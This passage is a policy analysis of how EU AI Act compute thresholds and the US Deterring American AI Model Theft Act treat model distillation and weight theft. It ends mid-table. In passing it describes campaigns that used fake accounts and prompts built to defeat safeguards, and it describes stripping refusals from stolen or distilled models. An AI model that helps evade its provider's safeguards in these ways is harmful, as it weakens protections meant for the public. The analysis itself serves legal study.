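The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They seem not to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines on general-purpose models from 2026, but it gives two different dates for them and describes the same 10²³ test, so these are probably the 2025 guidelines. It also lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold in the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026.

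### Which operations the Commission counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. It then gives examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Compute | Counts toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| The student's own pre-training and later training | yes |
| Training of any existing weights on which the developer built the student | yes |
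| Generating private training data, including answers the developer discarded | yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training the teacher ("parent model") used in distillation | no |
| Training a reward model that scores the student's attempts | no |

Under the Commission's approach, a developer that obtains a copy of a teacher's weights and trains them further therefore has to count all the compute used to train the teacher, while a developer that distils the same teacher through an API counts none of it.

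The Commission doesn't explain why it excludes the teacher's training, which its general rule seems to include. The reason may be the wording of recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which cumulative compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Anthropic, for example, didn't train Claude to enhance a competitor's student model. This reasoning is weaker when a company trains a teacher specifically to distil it, but the exclusion covers that case too. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

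The rules are less clear about a teacher that only grades the student's attempts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. Its general rule suggests that developers should count the latter, since the grades help to improve the student.

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) instead says that the developer of a distilled or quantized version of a model above 10²³ operations must count the original's compute as well. This is right for quantized versions, which reuse the original weights, but for distilled models it is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of parent models. For the 10²³ test, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which excludes even the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs.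 The disagreement affects few student models in practice, because even a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, exceeds 10²³ operations by itself.

### One student, three totals

Take a student with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The training data includes 100 billion tokens written by a closed teacher. Assume that the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The usual formulas for training and generating text give three possible totals:

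| What the developer counts | Operations added | Student's total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 100 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Also the teacher's writing | 2 × 500 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁹ = 1 × 10²³ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Also the teacher's training | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 5.1 × 10²⁶ | yes, by a factor of about 50 |

The Commission counts 6.1 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations if the teacher's text is private, as it would normally be after a distillation campaign, and 6 × 10²⁴ if the developer downloaded the text from a public collection. The difference is under 2%, and the Commission accepts estimates that the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

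Discarded answers can add more compute. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of what the teacher generates, the teacher has to generate a trillion tokens, and the student's total rises to 7 × 10²⁴. For discarded answers to push the total over the threshold, the teacher would have to generate about 4 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept one in 40. That would cost $60 million at $15 per million tokens. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers therefore matters only for students already near the threshold.

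### What the student's developer can know about the teacher

To count the compute used to generate the teacher's output, the student's developer needs to know how many tokens the teacher generated and how many parameters it uses for each. Providers of closed models rarely publish the parameter figure, and when they hide the reasoning trace, customers can't read all the tokens either. The AI Office acknowledged in its draft guidelines that a developer using another company's model, or buying a finished dataset, might not know the compute involved or the share of answers that were discarded. It proposed to accept reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method. The final guidelines omit that passage but allow approximations in general.

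A rough guess of the teacher's active parameter count is usually good enough. If the teacher in the example had between 100 billion and 2 trillion active parameters, the student's total compute would be between 6.0 × 10²⁴ and 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer would know even less about the teacher's training compute. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article from May 2026, notes that developers haven't officially published exact figures for closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, so outsiders must rely on estimates. But a rule that counted this compute wouldn't always require an exact figure. The student in the example would exceed the threshold if its teacher had taken more than 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It is safe to assume that a leading closed model took more than that, since the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B, from 2024, at about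 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Training compute is much harder to guess for a company's cheaper models. A cheaper model may itself have been distilled from a larger one, so the rule would have to specify how far back to count.

The Commission is better placed to find out the teacher's compute, because providers must report a model's compute to two significant figures when they notify it of a model above the threshold. The Commission must keep such information confidential, but it could add the teacher's compute to the student's without telling the student's developer the number. This would work only if the developer named its teacher, and a company that had used false accounts would have good reason not to.

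### Small models under a rule of inheritance

Counting the teacher's training in full would affect many models that nobody considers dangerous. A student with 1 billion parameters that learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers would be assigned the same 5 × 10²⁶ operations as the student with 100 billion. University researchers who did what Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini could, after 26 minutes of training, have a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk.

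Ordinary web text would cause a similar problem, since it can contain many answers from other companies' models, as V3's training data did. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. That reason applies even more strongly to the teacher's training compute, which is much larger.

Providers can contest the presumption by showing that their model isn't among the most advanced. The developer of a 1-billion-parameter student model would have an easy case, but it would still have to notify the European Commission, supply the evidence and meet the stricter duties until the Commission accepted its arguments. A large company can handle this as routine administration, but a university group might decide not to release the model in the EU.

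A narrower rule could count the teacher's compute only if the student learned from a large amount of the teacher's text and came close to its abilities. New York's clause, for instance, required similar capabilities. But a regulator that has measured the student's abilities already knows what the compute threshold is supposed to indicate, so it would learn little more by adding the teacher's operations.

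### A company that distils its own model

The European Commission's rules are stricter when the same company owns both models, though how much stricter depends on how the company makes the student. The Commission regards a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and treats everything the provider does to it afterwards as further development of the same model. It mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. So if a company shrinks a model that exceeds the threshold and uses distillation to restore some of the lost quality, the stricter duties probably still apply to the smaller version.

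A student with its own pre-training run of 10 trillion tokens is harder to classify. The AI Office said in its draft that a second large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. This isn't explicit in the final guidelines, but their definition of a model's life suggests the same conclusion. The student would then have its own total, 6.1 × 10²⁴, even though the company had also paid to train the teacher.

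However, the company may still owe the duties that apply to the teacher even if it never releases the teacher. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A teacher that generates the training data for a commercial student could fit that description. The company would then have to assess the teacher's risks, though it might still owe only the ordinary duties for the student it sells.

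### The one-third test

Most distillers start from somebody else's open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama, instead of pre-training a student. The Commission considers the company that modifies a model to be its new provider, and therefore responsible for the result, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission treats that as an indication of such a change.

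If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The one-third test applies to changes in a model's weights, so a developer who distills Claude through an API is modifying the base model they train on Claude's answers, not Claude. When DeepSeek distilled into the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it added about 0.05% to the original's compute, so under this test it would not be the provider of its own distilled model. The result would be the same if the original's compute were unknown, because the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 18 times what DeepSeek added.

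That is an odd result for a model that did far better at competition maths than Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. DLA Piper reports that it has seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly change what a model could do, using far less than a third of the original compute, so it thinks a significant change is possible well below the limit. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could agree in a particular case. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed one third. Those that exceed it with an ordinary general-purpose model have to document only their changes and the new training data.

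The same test applies to base models above 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3 405B on 64 billion tokens of a closed model's answers would take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or 0.4% of the Austrian estimate for Llama's original training. The resulting model would be above the threshold because the base model's compute counts toward it, but the distiller normally wouldn't become its provider.

The AI Office's draft would have covered one further case. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. Under the draft, the second company would have been the provider of a model with systemic risk because its work took the model over the threshold. The final test doesn't include this condition, and the second company's compute is only 22% of the original model's, which is less than the required one third.

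### Designation on other grounds

A student model can also enter the stricter class because of its capabilities. Under the Act, a model that matches the most advanced models has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But a benchmark score can't trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts further legislation, called a delegated act. Until then, a provider whose model stays below 10²⁵ floating-point operations generally has no duty to report it, so the Commission has to designate the model itself.

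Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* gives the first three criteria as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists others, including the types of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, and how widely people in the EU use it. Having a powerful teacher isn't a separate criterion in these summaries, but the Commission could consider it when assessing the quality of the training data. Because the Commission can also designate a model for its impact, a popular student might qualify even if it were clearly weaker than its teacher.

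This route could matter for Kimi K3, whose training data is of unknown size. K3's training would exceed 10²⁵ operations after about 33 trillion tokens if it has 50 billion active parameters, or after about 17 trillion if it has 100 billion. The Commission's guidelines include examples of much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so K3 could be on either side of the threshold. If it is below, the Commission could still point to its benchmark results and number of users, without proving that Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

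The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The provider's stricter duties start when the Commission tells it that the model has been designated, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation is slower than the compute test, which requires providers to estimate their compute before pre-training starts. People may already have downloaded an open-weight student model by the time the Commission designates it.

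The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII by early December 2026. Its AI Office began enforcement in late August with formal requests for information, dated 24 August in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests could help the AI Office learn which developers trained on another model's outputs. The AI Office can also evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient.

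Designation may become more important if the Commission raises the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ operations. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. A higher threshold would spare many ordinary models the stricter duties, but more distilled models that perform better than their own compute suggests could also fall below it.

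## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the law on how access is gained

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), a bill in the US Congress, would let the government sanction foreign companies for how they obtained a closed model's answers, whatever they then built with them. New York and the EU instead classify finished models by their compute, cost or abilities. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, but neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December.

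### What the bill counts as an attack

The text that Huizenga introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
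- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Because meeting one condition is enough, the bill covers a customer who pays under their own name, deceives nobody and secretly trains a rival model on the answers. The bill sets no minimum number of queries and applies even if the student model performs poorly.

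Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from its volume, timing, focus on particular capabilities, coordination between accounts, or match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence when it linked MiniMax's requests to MiniMax's own product plans. Training that complies with the owner's terms is never an attack.

Under the bill, a model is closed-source if its owner is American, keeps the weights private, sets terms of use and gives access only through an interface it controls. Unlike New York's clause, the bill doesn't limit distillation to particular methods, so a developer that uses a closed model only to grade its student model's attempts is still using it to "improve another AI model".

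The term "entity of concern" covers foreign companies based in China or Russia, or owned or directed from there, and the Secretary of State could add other countries from an existing export control list. It also covers any other foreign person who carries out or attempts an extraction attack, so a company in Paris can qualify. It excludes American companies, so xAI would not have been covered for distilling OpenAI's technology.

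### The list and the sanctions

The bill as introduced would give the Secretary of State 180 days to determine which entities of concern had carried out attacks, how, and whether foreign governments helped. In the same assessment, the Secretary would name "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get around an AI provider's location restrictions. The government could then act in three ways.

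The bill would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of entities that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. If Congress passed it in December 2026 and the assessment took the full 180 days, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would be about a year old and might no longer qualify.

A committee of government agencies would also vote on whether to put attackers, account suppliers and their majority-owned affiliates on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that face special export licensing. As written, the bill requires a vote only on attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. The vote is due within 210 days of enactment, so if officials used all the time allowed for both the assessment and the vote, they would be considering only about 30 days of attacks. Commerce could still list companies for earlier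 attacks under its existing powers.

Blocking sanctions have no such limit. The president could freeze the American property of any entity the assessment identified, including for past attacks, and prohibit transactions involving that property. There are exceptions for food, medicine and other humanitarian purposes.

The president "may" impose these sanctions but doesn't have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a section-by-section analysis of the bill, defends this discretion, arguing that a president can offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops its campaign and makes verifiable commitments. It also suggests that the assessment could provide evidence, missing from the public record, of how much each Chinese developer depended on distillation.

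The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the information-sharing systems and reports would cost $35 million through 2031. The office expects very few additional people and companies to face export penalties or sanctions because of the bill.

### From the committee to the defence bill

The committee amended the bill before approving it on 22 April. The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records that the vote was unanimous. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the approved version would have the Commerce Department share information about threats with American model owners. The bill as introduced provided only for owners to share information with Commerce.

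Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which Congress nearly always passes. A coalition requested this in FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), which also backed several bills on chips. Huizenga drafted the amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which left the definition of an attack unchanged but moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to Commerce.

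The House passed its defence bill in July (House Republican Conference, *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). In the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, the amendment under Huizenga's name concerns missile technology for Australia and the United Kingdom, so his model-theft text apparently never came to a vote. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's bill with a separate version from the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Negotiators could still add the model-theft provisions to a final text. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to adopt the model-theft bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

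### The White House memorandum

The day after the committee vote, Michael Kratsios issued memorandum NSTM-4 to federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. InfoCom's *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026) summarises the allegations that the campaigns used tens of thousands of fake accounts and prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and produced copies at a fraction of the original cost, sometimes with weakened safety protections.

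Sokhansanj quotes Kratsios as calling distillation a "vital part" of creating open models when developers use it legitimately. The campaigns Kratsios condemned were large and concealed, but the third condition in H.R. 8283 requires neither scale nor concealment. A small foreign developer that openly broke a provider's terms would be an attacker under the bill, but wouldn't fit Kratsios's description of the problem.

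The memorandum committed the administration to share intelligence with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them. The only commitment on punishment was to "explore a range of measures". The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

### What the bill leaves alone

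The bill puts no duty on a distilled model. Its application depends on who queried the teacher and how, as these cases show:

| Case | Does the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company collects Claude's answers through false accounts | yes |
| A Canadian university pays for the answers under its own name and trains a student model against the provider's terms | yes, under the third condition |
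| An American company does the same | no, it isn't foreign |
| A Chinese company distils an American open-weight model | no, the teacher isn't closed |
| A Chinese company downloads answers that someone else collected | probably not, it didn't query the teacher |
| A foreign hacker copies the teacher's weights | probably not, for the same reason |

The bill's definition doesn't cover a hacker who copies a model's weights, which is surprising in a bill about model theft, though other laws already do. The definition refers to "querying", and copying a file doesn't involve querying the model. Huizenga lists weights among the "capabilities" that attackers acquire, but only in an introductory statement of Congress's views, which has no legal force.

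The Chinese company that uses false accounts and the one that downloads the data could train identical student models on the same text, but the government could sanction only the first. Neither company would have to test its model, report it or apply for a licence before releasing it, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. By contrast, the 2025 export control would have continued to cover stolen weights even after fine-tuning.

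Sanctions on a developer could still make its model harder to use. Just Security warns that blocking a Chinese company would affect payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms that build products on its open-weight models. Those firms may have had no part in the distillation. The effect would depend on which transactions the Treasury allowed, and would be the same if the company had built the model without distillation.

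### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Supporters of the bill speak of theft, but Sokhansanj goes through the existing laws and finds that most of them don't support that description.

A provider's simplest claim is breach of contract. Most distillation campaigns break the provider's terms, so the provider can close the accounts or sue. But the real customer is often abroad and using a false name, and someone who later downloads the model's answers may never have agreed to the terms. Sokhansanj also objects that if every breach of terms were theft, the word "theft" would have no clear limit.

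Copyright protects a model's software code, but a distiller never sees the code. US copyright requires a human author, so a chatbot's answer may be protected only if a person contributed enough to it, and that person would normally be the customer, not the provider. Patent law doesn't help the provider either, since training on a model's answers doesn't in itself use a patented method.

Trade secret law is a closer fit. Model weights can qualify as a trade secret because they are valuable and providers guard them. The model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, since anyone with an account can get them. But a provider could argue that someone using thousands of coordinated accounts can learn much more about the model than any ordinary customer could.

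The best precedent for this is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. A federal appeals court let a company pursue a trade secret claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes. Each quote was public, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough of them to compete with the database's owner. The comparison is weak because collecting Claude's answers, however many, doesn't reproduce its weights, whereas collecting enough quotes can reproduce part of a database. *Compulife* also involved allegations of copied code.

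A claim based on hidden reasoning traces could be stronger, since providers do keep them secret. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full traces, but a court may have to consider the question if an attempt like the one OpenAI reported in September succeeds. Even then, the stolen secret would be the traces, not the weights.

### Computer fraud after *Van Buren*

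The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. It covers people who enter a part of the system that is closed to them, but generally not those who use an open part for an improper purpose. A paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers therefore probably doesn't violate the CFAA, even if Anthropic's terms forbid it.

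Access through false accounts is legally different, especially after a provider has banned the user. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. A distiller who returns under a new identity after a ban is in a similar position. But the *Cuomo* defendants obtained records that were closed to the public, while a distiller obtains the kind of answers the provider sells to everyone else. Sokhansanj still considers the CFAA the most promising basis for legal action.

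It matches the first two conditions in H.R. 8283 fairly well and the third hardly at all. The bill would therefore add the most where current law is weakest, by allowing sanctions for a breach of terms even when no one used a false identity. It would also let the government act against companies that American courts can't easily reach.

None of these laws treats distillation as taking the weights. Someone who broke into a provider's servers and copied the weights would have entered a closed system and taken a trade secret. A distiller receives only text, though it may have lied to get an account.

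### Whether sanctions are the right response

In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the advocacy organisation FDD Action argues for sanctions so that Chinese companies lose more from distillation attacks than they gain. It regards the attacks as a way round the chip controls, since a company can distil an American model instead of building its own. Huizenga gave a further reason in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, pointing to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and saying it was critical to stop China from stealing such advances.

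The answers collected in the three campaigns that Anthropic first reported cost around $1 million by the earlier estimate, so even a modest chance of blocking sanctions could deter a company with a large international business, such as Alibaba. A smaller developer that mainly publishes open weights has less to lose. The Entity List would probably have less effect than blocking sanctions, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Both penalties would also depend on the government identifying the right company behind accounts designed to hide it.

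The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, wants Congress to pass the bill after changing it. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, proposes that Congress should:

1. define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, so that breaking a company's terms is not enough
2. publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the attackers list
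3. protect open-source development, academic research and security testing by statute
4. explain how the government's own AI development complies with the bill's standards.

Her first change matters most because providers write their own terms and change them often, so the third condition in effect lets a company decide which foreign customers the government may sanction. Without that condition, the Canadian university in the table would not risk sanctions, and the government could still act against every campaign that used false accounts. The second change would help outsiders check accusations that are now based largely on providers' private logs. Her fourth point concerns the Defense Department, which wants models without usage restrictions and may be tempted to use training to get around commercial models' refusals. She considers this quite different from fraud if the government has lawfully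 bought or licensed the models, but she wants Congress to make that explicit.

Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. He worries more that if Congress defined distillation as trade secret theft to punish Chinese companies, American providers might later use the same definition to sue domestic competitors. The providers would then gain something like a property right in text their models generated, even though they trained those models on other people's writing and benefited from open-source software and published research.

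Nathan Lambert worries that broad restrictions on distillation could hurt open models and researchers who have no frontier model of their own, because distillation helps developers train small models, many of which they release openly. H.R. 8283 wouldn't directly expose American researchers to sanctions, but their foreign colleagues would be protected only if they had the provider's permission. The exception for authorised training does little for them if the provider forbids all training on its outputs, so Maldonado's statutory protection for research would be worth having.

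### Proposals without sanctions

On 22 October 2026, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. One of the sponsors complained that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). MeriTalk reports that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to start within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for establishing them. NIST's technical definition could be narrower than Huizenga's, which would leave the government with one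 definition for defence and another for sanctions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limits how much they exchange. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that sharing this information is lawful, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014, and that Congress then pass a permanent antitrust exemption. Sokhansanj also supports a limited exemption.

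In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. It would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain AI security risks, including unauthorised access for the benefit of adversary countries, and give them a defence against antitrust claims for doing so. The amendment defines unauthorised access to include both copying a model's weights and systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". It therefore treats distillation and the theft of weights alike, but only for the purpose of sharing warnings, and it creates no penalty for distillers.

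## Should a distilled model count as access to the weights?

The amendment by Senators Schiff and Banks puts stolen weights and distillation in one definition because companies need to warn each other about both. A rule that regulates the resulting model needs a better reason to treat them alike. The thief and the distiller both get a model they can run without the provider's permission, but the two models differ in what they can do, what they cost and how quickly they go out of date.

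### The thief and the distiller compared

In this table, the distiller is assumed to have only hosted access to the teacher. The last column shows whether each difference matters more for misuse, such as help with crimes or weapons, or for competition between companies and countries.

| Property | Thief of the weights | Maker of a student | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capability | all of it | part of it, usually more in maths and code than in science | both |
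| Breadth | everything the model can do, including what the provider blocks | mainly the skills in the collected answers | misuse |
| Time and cost | hours to copy, after a difficult break-in | weeks of collecting, perhaps $1 million for a large set of answers | competition |
| Chips and base model | chips to run a very large model | chips to train and run a model, and usually someone else's base model | both |
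| Monitoring | none after the theft | possible during collection, none afterwards | misuse |
| Safeguards | refusals the thief can train away, without the provider's separate filters | perhaps some inherited refusals, also removable | misuse |
| Study of the original | complete | only through its answers | both |
| Dependence on the teacher | none, though the copy ages | new answers needed to keep up with new versions | competition |

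Someone who has already broken in can copy the weights quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Running the copy is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of 13 H100 chips. A distilled model, or student, with 32 billion parameters fits on one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that distillation helps to move AI from cloud data centres, whose operators could check their customers, to hardware that users control. A small criminal group might therefore find a student more practical than the stolen original. But a thief who has the original's weights can also train a student on its token probabilities.

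For misuse, one dangerous skill may be enough if the model doesn't refuse to use it. Someone who steals the weights has a large advantage over a distiller here. Fable 5's classifiers block hacking requests, but the underlying model can hack, and a thief would get that ability without the classifiers. A distiller can train only on the answers the provider lets through. If the provider's filters fail or don't cover a skill, the distiller's disadvantage is much smaller. The student may also have weaker restrictions than its teacher, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* warns.

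Someone who steals the weights can also test millions of prompts against the model's built-in refusals without anyone watching, and then try the successful ones on the hosted version. A distiller can run the same tests on the student model, but that model may not have the same weaknesses as the original.

For competition, the important abilities are the ones customers pay for, and a student can come close to its teacher in those. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how such abilities spread:

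performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ converts it into operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ, and better algorithms improve fₐ. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of performance, but it also lets the biggest spenders reach a higher one, so they stay ahead.

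Distillation from a competitor, by contrast, improves fₐ mainly for companies that are behind, because the leader has no better model to learn from. The followers catch up without the leader moving further ahead. When the leader improves, they have to collect answers from the new model, as MiniMax did within a day of a new Claude release. A stolen copy of the weights also falls behind, but the thief can continue training it from the point the leader had reached.

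A student model can harm a provider's business nearly as much as a stolen copy of its model, while being much less useful to a criminal. A law meant to protect an American lead in AI and one meant to prevent attacks could reasonably treat the same student differently.

### Giving the student its teacher's legal status

The simplest rule would apply the teacher's legal requirements to the student as well. If exporting the teacher's weights required a licence, so would exporting the student's. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, includes a similar proposal to regulate every student whose teacher exceeds the compute threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. A company couldn't avoid the rules by distilling a teacher it never releases, and the regulator wouldn't have to measure the student.

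A principle in Just Security's article on model outputs seems to support treating a distilled model like copied weights. Export controls on technical data depend on the content, so a missile schematic is as sensitive in a chat window as in a leaked document. By the same reasoning, the law should treat a dangerous ability the same way whether somebody acquired it by copying weights or by training a model on another model's answers. But this justifies equal treatment only when the distilled model has the ability. The article also describes weights and outputs as fundamentally different problems.

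Pistillo and Villalobos expected their approach to be easy to enforce because fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10²⁵ operations when they wrote in early 2025. But that figure counts possible teachers, and one teacher can have thousands of students. They also mention that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, and they treat such numbers as a reason not to track every case of fine-tuning. Small distilled models are about as easy to make as these modified versions.

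It would also be hard to prove which model a student was distilled from. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that outsiders most likely can't know with certainty whether a company has used a closed model's outputs. They could look for signs by distilling several known teachers into new models and comparing the linguistic traces with those in the suspect's model. If weights were stolen, probably only the victim would notice, but an investigator who obtained both sets of weights could compare them directly, and ordinary fine-tuning would leave most of them close to the original.

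The rule makes more sense when one company owns both models, because the company knows which teacher it used and has records that an inspector can check. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered "derivatives" of large models, including some modified in ways other than fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos think this category could have included distillation. But the bill required a derivative to be a copy of the original model or to contain one, and a student trained through an API does not meet that requirement.

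### Adding the teacher's compute

A second answer keeps training compute as the test but counts some or all of the operations used to train the teacher toward the distilled model's total. The usefulness of this approach depends on how well training compute works as a test.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* makes the fullest case for using training compute as a regulatory threshold. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud company can verify it without learning how the model works. It is also hard to manipulate. A developer could deliberately lower a model's benchmark score without reducing its underlying ability, but with a given training method, using less compute normally produces a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small developers. At the paper's prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million.

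Some supporters of compute thresholds accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. It predicts how well a model will predict text, but that is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and the model's abilities are only a rough guide to how much harm it could cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Distillation makes the compromise worse because it lets a developer use less compute without a proportionate loss of capability. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that, partly for this reason, the EU's thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy.

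Gupta and Reddie go further in *The LLM Mirage*, arguing that compute thresholds protect against the wrong thing. The Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters on small onboard computers, far below any threshold written for large language models. This is a good argument against relying on compute to control weapons, but a less persuasive one against using compute to select general-purpose models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler recommend only the latter, and leave dangerous specialised models partly to other rules.

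In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) keeps the training-compute thresholds as a first screen but thinks they can't be enough, because users can now get more out of a model without further training by letting it reason longer, sampling many answers or giving it tools.

Adding the teacher's operations to the student's total would fix one defect of the threshold, which omits work that contributed to the student's ability. But it is hard to decide how much to add. Pistillo and Villalobos' second proposal avoids adding the whole amount. Where a developer used distillation, they would divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduced the compute needed, which they put at up to ten. At a factor of ten, a threshold of 10²⁶ would become 10²⁵ for students, and the EU's 10²⁵ would become 10²⁴.

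The factor of ten is only a rough figure. Their examples include students that matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, and one that a developer distilled with 50 times less. Several others compare the models' sizes instead of their compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure savings. The difference matters, as a student with 6 × 10²⁴ operations of its own shows:

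| Assumed saving | Compute needed without a teacher |
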